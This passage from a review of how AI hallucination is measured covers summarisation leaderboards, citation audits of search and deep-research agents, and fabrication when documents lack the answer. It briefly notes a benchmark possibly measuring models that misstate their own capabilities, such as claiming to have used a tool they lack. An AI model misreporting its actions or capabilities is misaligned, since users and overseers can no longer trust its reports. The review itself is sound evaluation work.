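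The prompt also changed, and the verifier may have changed too. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the page for the original test, listed HHEM-2.1 as the verifier in August 2025 and linked to an older ranking based on HHEM-1.0. The announcement of the new test mentions only the commercial HHEM, without a version number. Vectara's rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same articles, prompt and version of HHEM. The figures above describe the models of late 2025. OpenAI, for example, has since released GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5's result is not a reliable guide to the newer model's rate.

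### FACTS Grounding

A second leaderboard, from Google, uses documents of similar maximum length but a wider range of tasks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four benchmarks, one of which, FACTS Grounding v2, tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Human contractors wrote requests for summaries, rewrites and answers to questions. One request, for example, is for the outcomes across three kinds of complication in a supplied study of pregnancy in women over 40. The contractors were told to avoid tasks that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so a model is less likely to fail because the problem itself is too hard.

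Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, evaluate each answer. An answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if it doesn't properly address the request. The final score averages the two judges' results. The table gives scores for 11 of the 15 models tested.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
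| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% ± 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 |

Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro (with an interval of about 2.3 to 8.1 points if the two results are independent). But on the FACTS benchmark for answering questions with a search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9%. A model can evidently become much better at finding correct answers without becoming more faithful to a document.

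Subtracting these scores from 100% does not give failure rates comparable with Vectara's. Gemini 3 Pro's rate would be 31% on FACTS, against 13.6% on Vectara's test, but the FACTS figure includes answers that were faithful but too vague or evasive to be useful. Vectara's summaries only have to be consistent with the article. The FACTS requests also call for long answers of several kinds, while Vectara's prompt always calls for a concise summary.

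The verifiers also differ, and both make errors. Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The published precision and recall imply that the human raters accepted about 79% of the answers as grounded, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77% and GPT-5 accepted 64%. If the judges behave similarly on the full benchmark, some of the answers that fail are well grounded. Converting a FACTS score into a Vectara rate would require running both verifiers on the same answers.

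The choice of judges may also bias the scores, because language models tend to favour their own outputs. Cheng and colleagues use two judges from different developers to reduce this bias, but those developers, Google and OpenAI, also made the four models at the top of the table. However, the judges don't favour every model from their developers, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini have the lowest scores.

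### What developers report about their own models

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its testing and safety. The card often includes a hallucination rate, but that rate may not measure how the model handles supplied documents.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error in these conversations and how often it repeats the flagged one. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. Even if some of the conversations involved uploaded documents, neither measure separates claims that the documents don't support from other factual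 errors.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, where lower is better. The benchmark appears in a table of alignment results, and the announcement doesn't describe its questions, so it may not concern documents or facts about the world at all. Elsewhere, OpenAI states that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is about the same ratio as between the two benchmark scores. The benchmark could therefore be a test of false claims such as having used a tool that the model doesn't have, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly make that connection.

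The figure was also unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported from archived copies of the announcement that Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, fell to 2% when OpenAI republished the page a few hours later, and was back at 4.2% by the next day. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original version and about a fifth in the republished one, so even the relative improvement depends on which version a reader saw. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is a lot of noise for a rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about the benchmark and omits the number of test items, so a confidence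 interval can't be calculated.

The announcement does include one test on long supplied texts, a version of the MRCR benchmark with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. MRCR requires a model to find one of several similar passages in a long conversation and reproduce it. Astra scored 100%, compared with 91.5% for Sol. A model that can do this should be less likely to miss what a document contains, but it could still add an unsupported claim when summarising the same text.

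Anthropic publishes similar measures of factuality. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. The questions, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, test what the model knows and whether it admits ignorance. None of these developer figures measures how often models add unsupported claims to summaries.

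### Are reasoning models less faithful?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They do better on mathematics and programming, but Vectara's results suggest that they add more unsupported claims when summarizing. The models Vectara names as exceeding 10% are all reasoning models, which it calls "thinking" models, while some of the lowest rates come from much smaller and cheaper models.

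The claim predates the new leaderboard. Vectara's *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents* links to an earlier company post on why DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3. Comparing these two models is more informative than comparing unrelated ones, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving the base version of V3 further training in reasoning. On the new leaderboard, R1's hallucination rate exceeds 10%, while that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later relative, is not far above the lowest rate of 3.3%. But V3.2 differs from R1 in other ways too, so the newer comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning.

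Other tests don't consistently show that reasoning makes models less faithful to documents. In the FACTS results, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest score, and GPT-5 both score far above GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. But o3 and o4-mini, which are also reasoning models, score well below GPT-4.1. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested 37 models, including 15 reasoning models, and ranked GPT-5 in its thinking mode first for controlling hallucinations. That study assesses both factual errors and consistency with the context, so a model with broad knowledge could rank highly without being especially faithful.

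One possible explanation for Vectara's results is that reasoning models write longer summaries. For length alone to account for the gap between 3.3% and 13.6%, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need about 4.4 times as many claims as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Any model above 10% would need at least three times as many as Flash-Lite. The two Gemini models had the same articles, the same limit of 20% and the same instruction to be concise, so a fourfold difference seems unlikely. Length may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. Vectara measures each model's average summary length in words, which allows a rough check for any pair of models.

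Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more conclusions from the text instead of staying close to its wording. Some of those conclusions would be mistakes, but HHEM would also wrongly flag some that follow from the article. The prompt bans inference, so even a valid inference breaks the instruction, though it still counts as supported under most of the definitions given earlier.

A direct test would be to have a model with optional reasoning summarise the same articles with reasoning on and off, once with no length target and once with a target of, say, 100 words, and then calculate the rate by claim and by answer. If length is the cause, the two modes should have similar rates by claim, and the gap by answer should largely disappear when the summaries are equally long. If reasoning itself is the cause, the gap should remain in both measures. People would also need to read a sample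 of the flagged claims to find out how many are inventions and how many are sound inferences that the verifier rejected.

Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training that produced it, so this experiment would miss any lasting effect of that training. Testing for such an effect requires pairs like DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. Even these pairs usually differ in more than reasoning, and only a developer could train two versions that differ in reasoning alone.

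## How often do citations in AI search answers and research reports fail to support the claims?

When a model finds its own sources on the web or in a database, it usually cites them so that readers can check each claim without seeing everything the model retrieved. Recent audits first check whether each link or identifier leads to a real source (an existence check), then whether that source supports the claim attached to it (a support check).

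Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gives an example of a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. A model asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%, and cited an article by its number in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The number belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions vaccines. A factuality check would have passed the claim, because the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text.

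Support is often a matter of degree. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, gives its judge five possible verdicts on a citation: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The judge marks a citation "partial" if the source backs only one part of the claim, and doesn't count a page that fails to load as a contradiction. It separately records whether the claim is true, and may use other sources for that verdict but not for the verdict on the citation.

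### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

Jeong's audit covers three open-weight models working as agents, meaning that they can use tools over several steps. The models answered unsolved biomedical research questions using ten tools that query databases such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. Because the questions have no answer key, a model can't score well by reproducing an expected source.

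Only about 35 of the 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had no matching record. Jeong's first pass counted more than ten times as many because it treated temporary database failures as missing records. Most of GLM-5.1's invented citations were clinical trial numbers that it had written from memory.

The 0.7% probably understates how often the models invent citations. PubMed numbers its articles roughly in sequence, so a made-up number in the right range will usually belong to some real article. Such a citation would pass the existence check and be caught only when someone compared the article with the claim.

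For the support check, the main judge, GLM-5.1, read the title and abstract of each cited record. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support it, which Jeong calls "wrong-paper" citations. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the check.

| Model | Real citations | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Wrong paper (Opus 4.7 as judge) |
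|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rate is close to its own. If each model counted equally, the wrong-paper rate would be 30.0%, but that figure depends heavily on GLM-5.1's 97 citations. GLM-5.1 judged those citations itself and may have been biased towards them. Both judges rated GLM-5.1's citations worst, but GLM-5.1 was more lenient on them than Opus 4.7 was, and stricter on those of the other two models.

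The treatment of partial support matters more than the choice of judge. If a citation must support the whole claim, the failure rate is 62.6% instead of 15.9%. Some of the partial cases may be sound, because a paper can contain a detail that its abstract omits. (Jeong's text also gives the partial share as 28.1%, but the figures for the three models work out to 46.7%.)

When 149 citations were checked again against the full papers, the wrong-paper rate was 16.1%, so reading only abstracts doesn't seem to explain the original 15.9%. However, the people who checked a sample were not medical experts, and they flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did. Their chance-adjusted agreement with the AI verdicts was at most 0.51, compared with 0.755 between the two AI judges. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge, until experts have checked it.

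Extracting the claims also caused errors. In about 11% of cases, Jeong's software passed the judge a fragment of a reference list instead of a claim, and the judge marked it as unsupported. Jeong extracted these again and had both models rejudge them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a way to pair claims with citations by parsing the report's formatting, without a language model.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that models cite real papers that don't support their claims because of how search systems choose documents. These systems look for texts on a similar topic. A search based on the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom will bring up papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. This could explain many of the partial cases, but it doesn't easily explain an eye study attached to a vaccine claim, where the model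 more likely wrote the wrong number.

Reference answers written by models for evaluations have the same problem. Jeong had a model write "gold" answers to the questions and found that nearly all of their PubMed citations existed, but about 74% of the cited papers didn't support the claims they were cited for. An evaluator who treated those citations as correct would penalise a model for citing better papers.

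### Citation accuracy in research reports

Deep research agents are products that run many web searches and then write a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these agents and 12 language models with ordinary web search on 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. Half the tasks were in Chinese and half in English.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each statement paired with its cited link, merged duplicates, and assessed whether the linked page's text gave enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it did, calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. A report with no citations scores zero, so a system whose citations are all accurate in 90 reports but that cites nothing in another 10 scores 90%.

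Rao and colleagues later tested whether the links in the stored outputs of ten of these systems still worked. They count a link as hallucinated if it fails and the Wayback Machine holds no copy. Their results come from the same set of reports, so the two measures can be set side by side:

| System (spring 2025) | Citation accuracy | Links that fail | Links classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
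| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 85.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 84.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 81.9% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
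| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

The other two research agents, Perplexity Deep Research and Grok Deeper Search, had citation accuracies of 90.2% and 83.6%. Two Perplexity search models with reasoning scored lowest, at 39.4% and 48.7%. Reports without citations may have lowered those averages.

A working link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim. OpenAI Deep Research had one of the lowest rates of hallucinated links but the lowest citation accuracy of the ten systems. For Gemini Deep Research, the share of unsupported statements (18.6%) almost equals the share of failed links (18.5%), probably by coincidence, since the other systems show no such match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more failed links than unsupported statements. Some pages may have gone offline between the two studies, which also used different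 units, as Rao and colleagues counted links while Du and colleagues counted pairs of statements and links.

Systems with similar citation accuracy can also produce very different numbers of bad citations. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported statements per report, which at 81% accuracy implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. OpenAI's agent would have had about 12, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fewer than one. These counts are approximate because the published accuracy is an average over tasks.

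Du and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with people on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported, which is good agreement but on a small sample. The reports date from April and May 2025, so the table describes products that have since changed. The metric is still in use, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). Rasheed and colleagues cite another audit, DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracies between 40% and 80%.

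*DRACO* (2026) uses 100 tasks drawn from real requests to Perplexity's research agent. Judges grade each report against a list of criteria that experts helped write for that task. The four groups of criteria cover accuracy, depth, presentation and citation quality. The grades measure how well a report meets its criteria, so they can't be converted into the share of citations that support their claims.

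### Links that lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, accounts for that gap. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

The types of failed links can suggest how a system produces its links. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI Deep Research were stale, meaning that the page had once existed, which is consistent with the system using an outdated search index. None of the failed links from the four smaller GPT systems were stale. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results, though each had only about 18 to 35 failed links.

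They describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as a failure if it blocked automated visitors. But gaps in the archive push the rates up, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues put expert-written questions from 32 fields to three models with web search and collected 168,021 links. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest share of failed links (4.2%), followed by GPT-5.1 (8.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.4%). Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

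This is the easiest citation failure to repair, because software can test a link without understanding the text. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link checker and let them revise their answers, confirmed failures fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's rate dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% on the questions in that experiment. The checker couldn't classify 10–20% of the final links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked visits. Of 600 such links tested in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

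### Claims without a citation

Citation accuracy covers only the citations a system gives. Citation recall also accounts for missing citations, because it measures the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the citations given for them, taken together.

A report can be good in other respects and still have poor citations. Of the three open-source research agents that *DREAM* (2026) tested, Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest on factuality, writing, coverage and reasoning. But it scored 4.78 out of 100 for citation integrity, because it rarely tied claims to particular sources. Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.03 for the same reason.

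Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured citation recall for three other open-source systems and traced the failures to the component that caused them. The systems were the top three open-source entries on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. Over 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for ModelScope's MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

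Each system divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the chapters. A claim can therefore go through three or four rewrites, and each one can change the claim or lose its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues test every agent only against the material it received, which they assume to be correct. If an agent faithfully copies an invention from an earlier agent, the earlier agent takes the blame. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge (GPT-5 mini) works through four tests and stops at the first failure:

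1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for a citation on the sentence itself. If there is none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these are not enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

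For example, suppose a researcher's note cites a company report for a sales figure. If the orchestrator changes the figure, it has hallucinated. If it copies the figure but drops the citation, the sentence is an uncited output. Verbatim excerpts get a simpler test of whether they are misleading without their context.

The table shows the share of sampled outputs in which each agent made a mistake of its own, based on roughly 110 to 200 samples per agent.

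| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, verbatim excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher took excerpts from single pages and wrote summaries that combined all the pages found for a query. The mistake rate was 3.8% for the excerpts and 62.0% for the summaries. This may be because combining sources is harder, although copying text is also easier than rewriting it. MS-Agent's searcher also wrote summaries, but of one page at a time, and its rate was only 0.9%.

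Hirsch and colleagues traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back to where the mistakes began. The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of these sentences in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Its share was this high in AI-Q and MS-Agent despite its fairly low mistake rate, partly because many faulty notes never make it into the report.

The method is also biased towards attributing failures to the orchestrator, because the search for errors starts there and stops at the first one. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted.

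Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, compared with 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. Most of the other errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were missing or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the internal numbers of the reporter's notes, which are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two use stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they haven't tested the same system with different models.

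Human annotators agreed with the automatic method on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The diagnosis still led to some simple fixes. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a set of 50 tasks, and giving it the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised it to 69.7%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so these gains are promising but uncertain.

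### Follow-up questions and legal research

The studies above test one request at a time, but people often ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play the user and ask two follow-ups after each opening question. The questions covered law, medicine, academic research and programming, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three fields, a judge searched for the cited source, read its full text where possible, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or its content didn't support the claim.

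With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had 38.2%. Fan and colleagues scored programming by answer and everything else by claim, so these averages mix two units. Without programming, the averages are 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

Web search reduced errors in references much more than errors in content. The figures below are for the research questions, half of which came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

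| Model | Wrong references | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could read but the models couldn't open from their search results. A model might therefore find the right paper, get only its title and abstract, and fill in the details itself.

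Outside programming, rates tended to rise in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that models treat their earlier mistakes as correct. To check the judge, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims. The judge agreed with their labels 97.0% of the time on references but only 87.9% on content, so the content rates are less certain.

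Fan and colleagues took 200 of this benchmark's 250 legal questions from Magesh and Surani's 2024 study, which found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time. In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 33.0% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2 hallucinated 35.6%, even with web search. GPT-5.2's rate without search was slightly lower, at 33.5%. These results don't show whether the commercial tools have improved, because Fan and colleagues tested general models on the open web instead of products with their own legal databases.

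### Which figures measure the same thing

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had at least one significant problem. That figure counts whole answers and includes problems with accuracy as well as sourcing, so it isn't a rate of failed citations.

The table converts the main results into failure rates.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
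|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Citations to real papers | The paper doesn't support the claim, even in part | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge |
| Du and colleagues | Statements with a link | The page doesn't give enough evidence | 6–61% |
| Rao and colleagues | Links in the same reports | The link fails and has no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Citations are missing or don't support the sentence | 41–93% |
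| Fan and colleagues, with search, without programming | Claims with a reference | The reference is wrong or doesn't support the claim | 29–53% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | News answers | Any significant problem | 45% |

Jeong's support check and Du and colleagues' citation accuracy are the most similar measures, since both check whether a cited source backs the claim. But Jeong's wrong-paper rate excludes partial support, while Du and colleagues' judge must answer yes or no and may reject many of those cases. Fan and colleagues check nearly the same thing on deliberately difficult material, and they include references that don't exist.

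The rates from Rao and colleagues and from Hirsch and colleagues measure other things. A working link may not support the claim it is cited for, and a report with excellent citations may have them for only half of its claims. In the 50-task test, before any repairs, AI-Q's citation precision (the counterpart of citation accuracy) was 87.6%, while its recall for the same reports was 64.5%. Its failure rate was therefore about 12% when counted over the citations it gave, and about 36% when counted over the claims that needed one.

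## What do models do when the sources do not contain the answer?

Many of the disagreements in the earlier studies were about degree, such as whether an abstract partly supports a claim or whether an inference goes too far. These disagreements mostly disappear when the documents contain nothing about the subject of the question. For example, if a user gives a model 50 leases and asks when Harlow Freight's lease expires, but none of the leases mentions that company, the model should abstain, and any date it gives is fabricated.

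Questions that the sources do not answer are the cleanest test of confident error, because the evaluator knows in advance that no specific answer can be right and only has to check whether the model gave one.

### Documents made from a database

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) ran this test on 35 open-weight models with a method called RIKER. In RIKER, software fills a database with entities, relationships and facts, then uses templates to turn the records into readable documents, whereas evaluators usually start with documents and have people work out the correct answers. Because the database contains every fact, software can also generate the questions and score the answers without human labels or an LLM judge. Changing the random seed produces a new set of documents and questions, which guards against models having seen the test in training.

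The questions come in 12 types. Four require a fact from one document, and six require combining several documents, for example to count or add things up. The last two ask for absent facts:

- Missing entity: no document mentions the person, company or thing in the question.
- Missing detail: the document exists but omits an optional field, such as a lease with no renewal date.

The fabrication rate is the error rate on these last two types together. Missing entities give clearer evidence than missing details, because when a detail is missing, a model might copy the value from a similar document, which is an unsupported claim but not an invention. The published rate doesn't distinguish between the two types, or between hedged and unhedged answers. If the scoring software doesn't recognise the wording of an abstention, it counts that honest answer as a fabrication.

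### Fabrication rates from 1% to 86%

Roig tested all 35 models on 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them on 128,000 tokens, and 11 on 200,000 tokens (very roughly 150,000 words). Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate for each of 12 models across all temperatures and hardware.

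| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
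| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | – |

At 32K tokens, seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and the median was about 26%. (By the published table, 20 models exceeded 25%, although Roig's text gives 17.)

These rates are percentages of unanswerable questions, not of all questions. If 50 of a company's 1,000 questions have no answer in its documents, a model with a rate of 26% would invent about 13 answers, or 1.3% of the total. It could also make mistakes on the other 950, which this rate doesn't cover.

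The best figure, 1.19%, is probably a little too low, because picking the lowest of several noisy results favours lucky runs. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 had rates of 1.59% and 1.88% on two kinds of hardware. Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same kind. The published percentages fit a set of 126 questions about facts missing from the sources, each asked eight times, which would make 1.19% equal to 12 fabricated answers out of 1,008. Repeating the questions shows how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't test the model on more questions.

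All 11 models tested at 200K tokens had fabrication rates above 10%, but the five with the lowest rates at 32K were not among them. GLM 4.5 might have stayed below 10%, since its rate at 128K was 3.19%.

Models usually fabricated more often when documents were longer, but the size of the increase varied widely. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had the same fabrication rate at 32K, but at 200K GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to most of the questions whose answers were not in the documents, while Qwen3 Next did so for about a tenth. GLM 4.7's rate fell at 128K and then rose sharply. A model's performance on short documents therefore poorly predicts its performance on long ones.

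Temperature mattered much less. Roig compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them, just over half.

Size also did not reliably predict how often a model fabricated. Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter version fabricated more often than its 8-billion version. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its resistance to fabrication better than its size does. This fits the Llama 3 models, but fabrication rates among the Qwen models range from 7% to 57%. Qwen3 4B had a rate of 57.4%, while a later version of the same size had a rate of 25.3%, which suggests that training matters more than family or size.

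### Finding facts and inventing them

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers when the sources don't contain them. Roig compared each model's fabrication rate with its accuracy on questions that a single document answers, and one often did not predict the other. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2% of these questions correctly at 32K tokens but invented answers to 49.5% of the questions about absent facts. GLM 4.5 Air had almost the same accuracy, 91.5%, but a fabrication rate of 3.4%.

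Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air would score nearly the same on a benchmark containing only answerable questions. But if 100 of 1,000 user questions had no answer in the documents, Llama 3.1 70B would invent answers to about 50 of them, and GLM 4.5 Air to about three.

All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% found more than 91% of the facts, and most of the models that were worst at finding facts also fabricated often. But many models that were good at finding facts still fabricated, so a low fabrication rate is a better sign of good fact-finding than the reverse. Roig calls finding facts and avoiding fabrication "weakly correlated", which slightly understates the link.

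Roig suggests that developers have to train resistance to fabrication separately. That is plausible, but the study compares finished models and doesn't test any training method.

The results have other limits. Text from templates is more regular than real contracts or reports, so both finding facts and noticing gaps could be easier or harder in practice. All the documents are in English. Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025 on models available then, and included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI software vendor, and discloses that a language model drafted most of the paper and made its tables, which people then reviewed. Nobody has yet repeated the results with another method, although Roig promises to release the documents, questions and raw answers.

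### Relevant documents that don't answer the question

In ordinary use, a search is more likely to return documents that are on topic but leave out the answer than documents unrelated to the question, which are rare. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to identify these cases. It defines a question's context, meaning the documents supplied with it, as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer.

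*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the "Page Not Found" error code, 404. The user states that the code is named after a room at a famous laboratory and asks which laboratory it was. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient to answer the question, while one about the usual causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient.

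The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so an evaluator can label a question and its documents without knowing the correct answer. The AIS test described earlier instead starts with a finished statement and checks whether a source supports it. Joren and colleagues also set rules for ambiguous cases. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because he could live in Paris, Texas. If the documents add that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, they become sufficient.

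People used this definition to label 115 difficult question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the context matched 81%.

Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the same 115 questions, 63 with sufficient context and 52 with insufficient context. The models are from 2024, so the results show how models behaved then. Within each group, one answer changes a model's percentage by almost two points.

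| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
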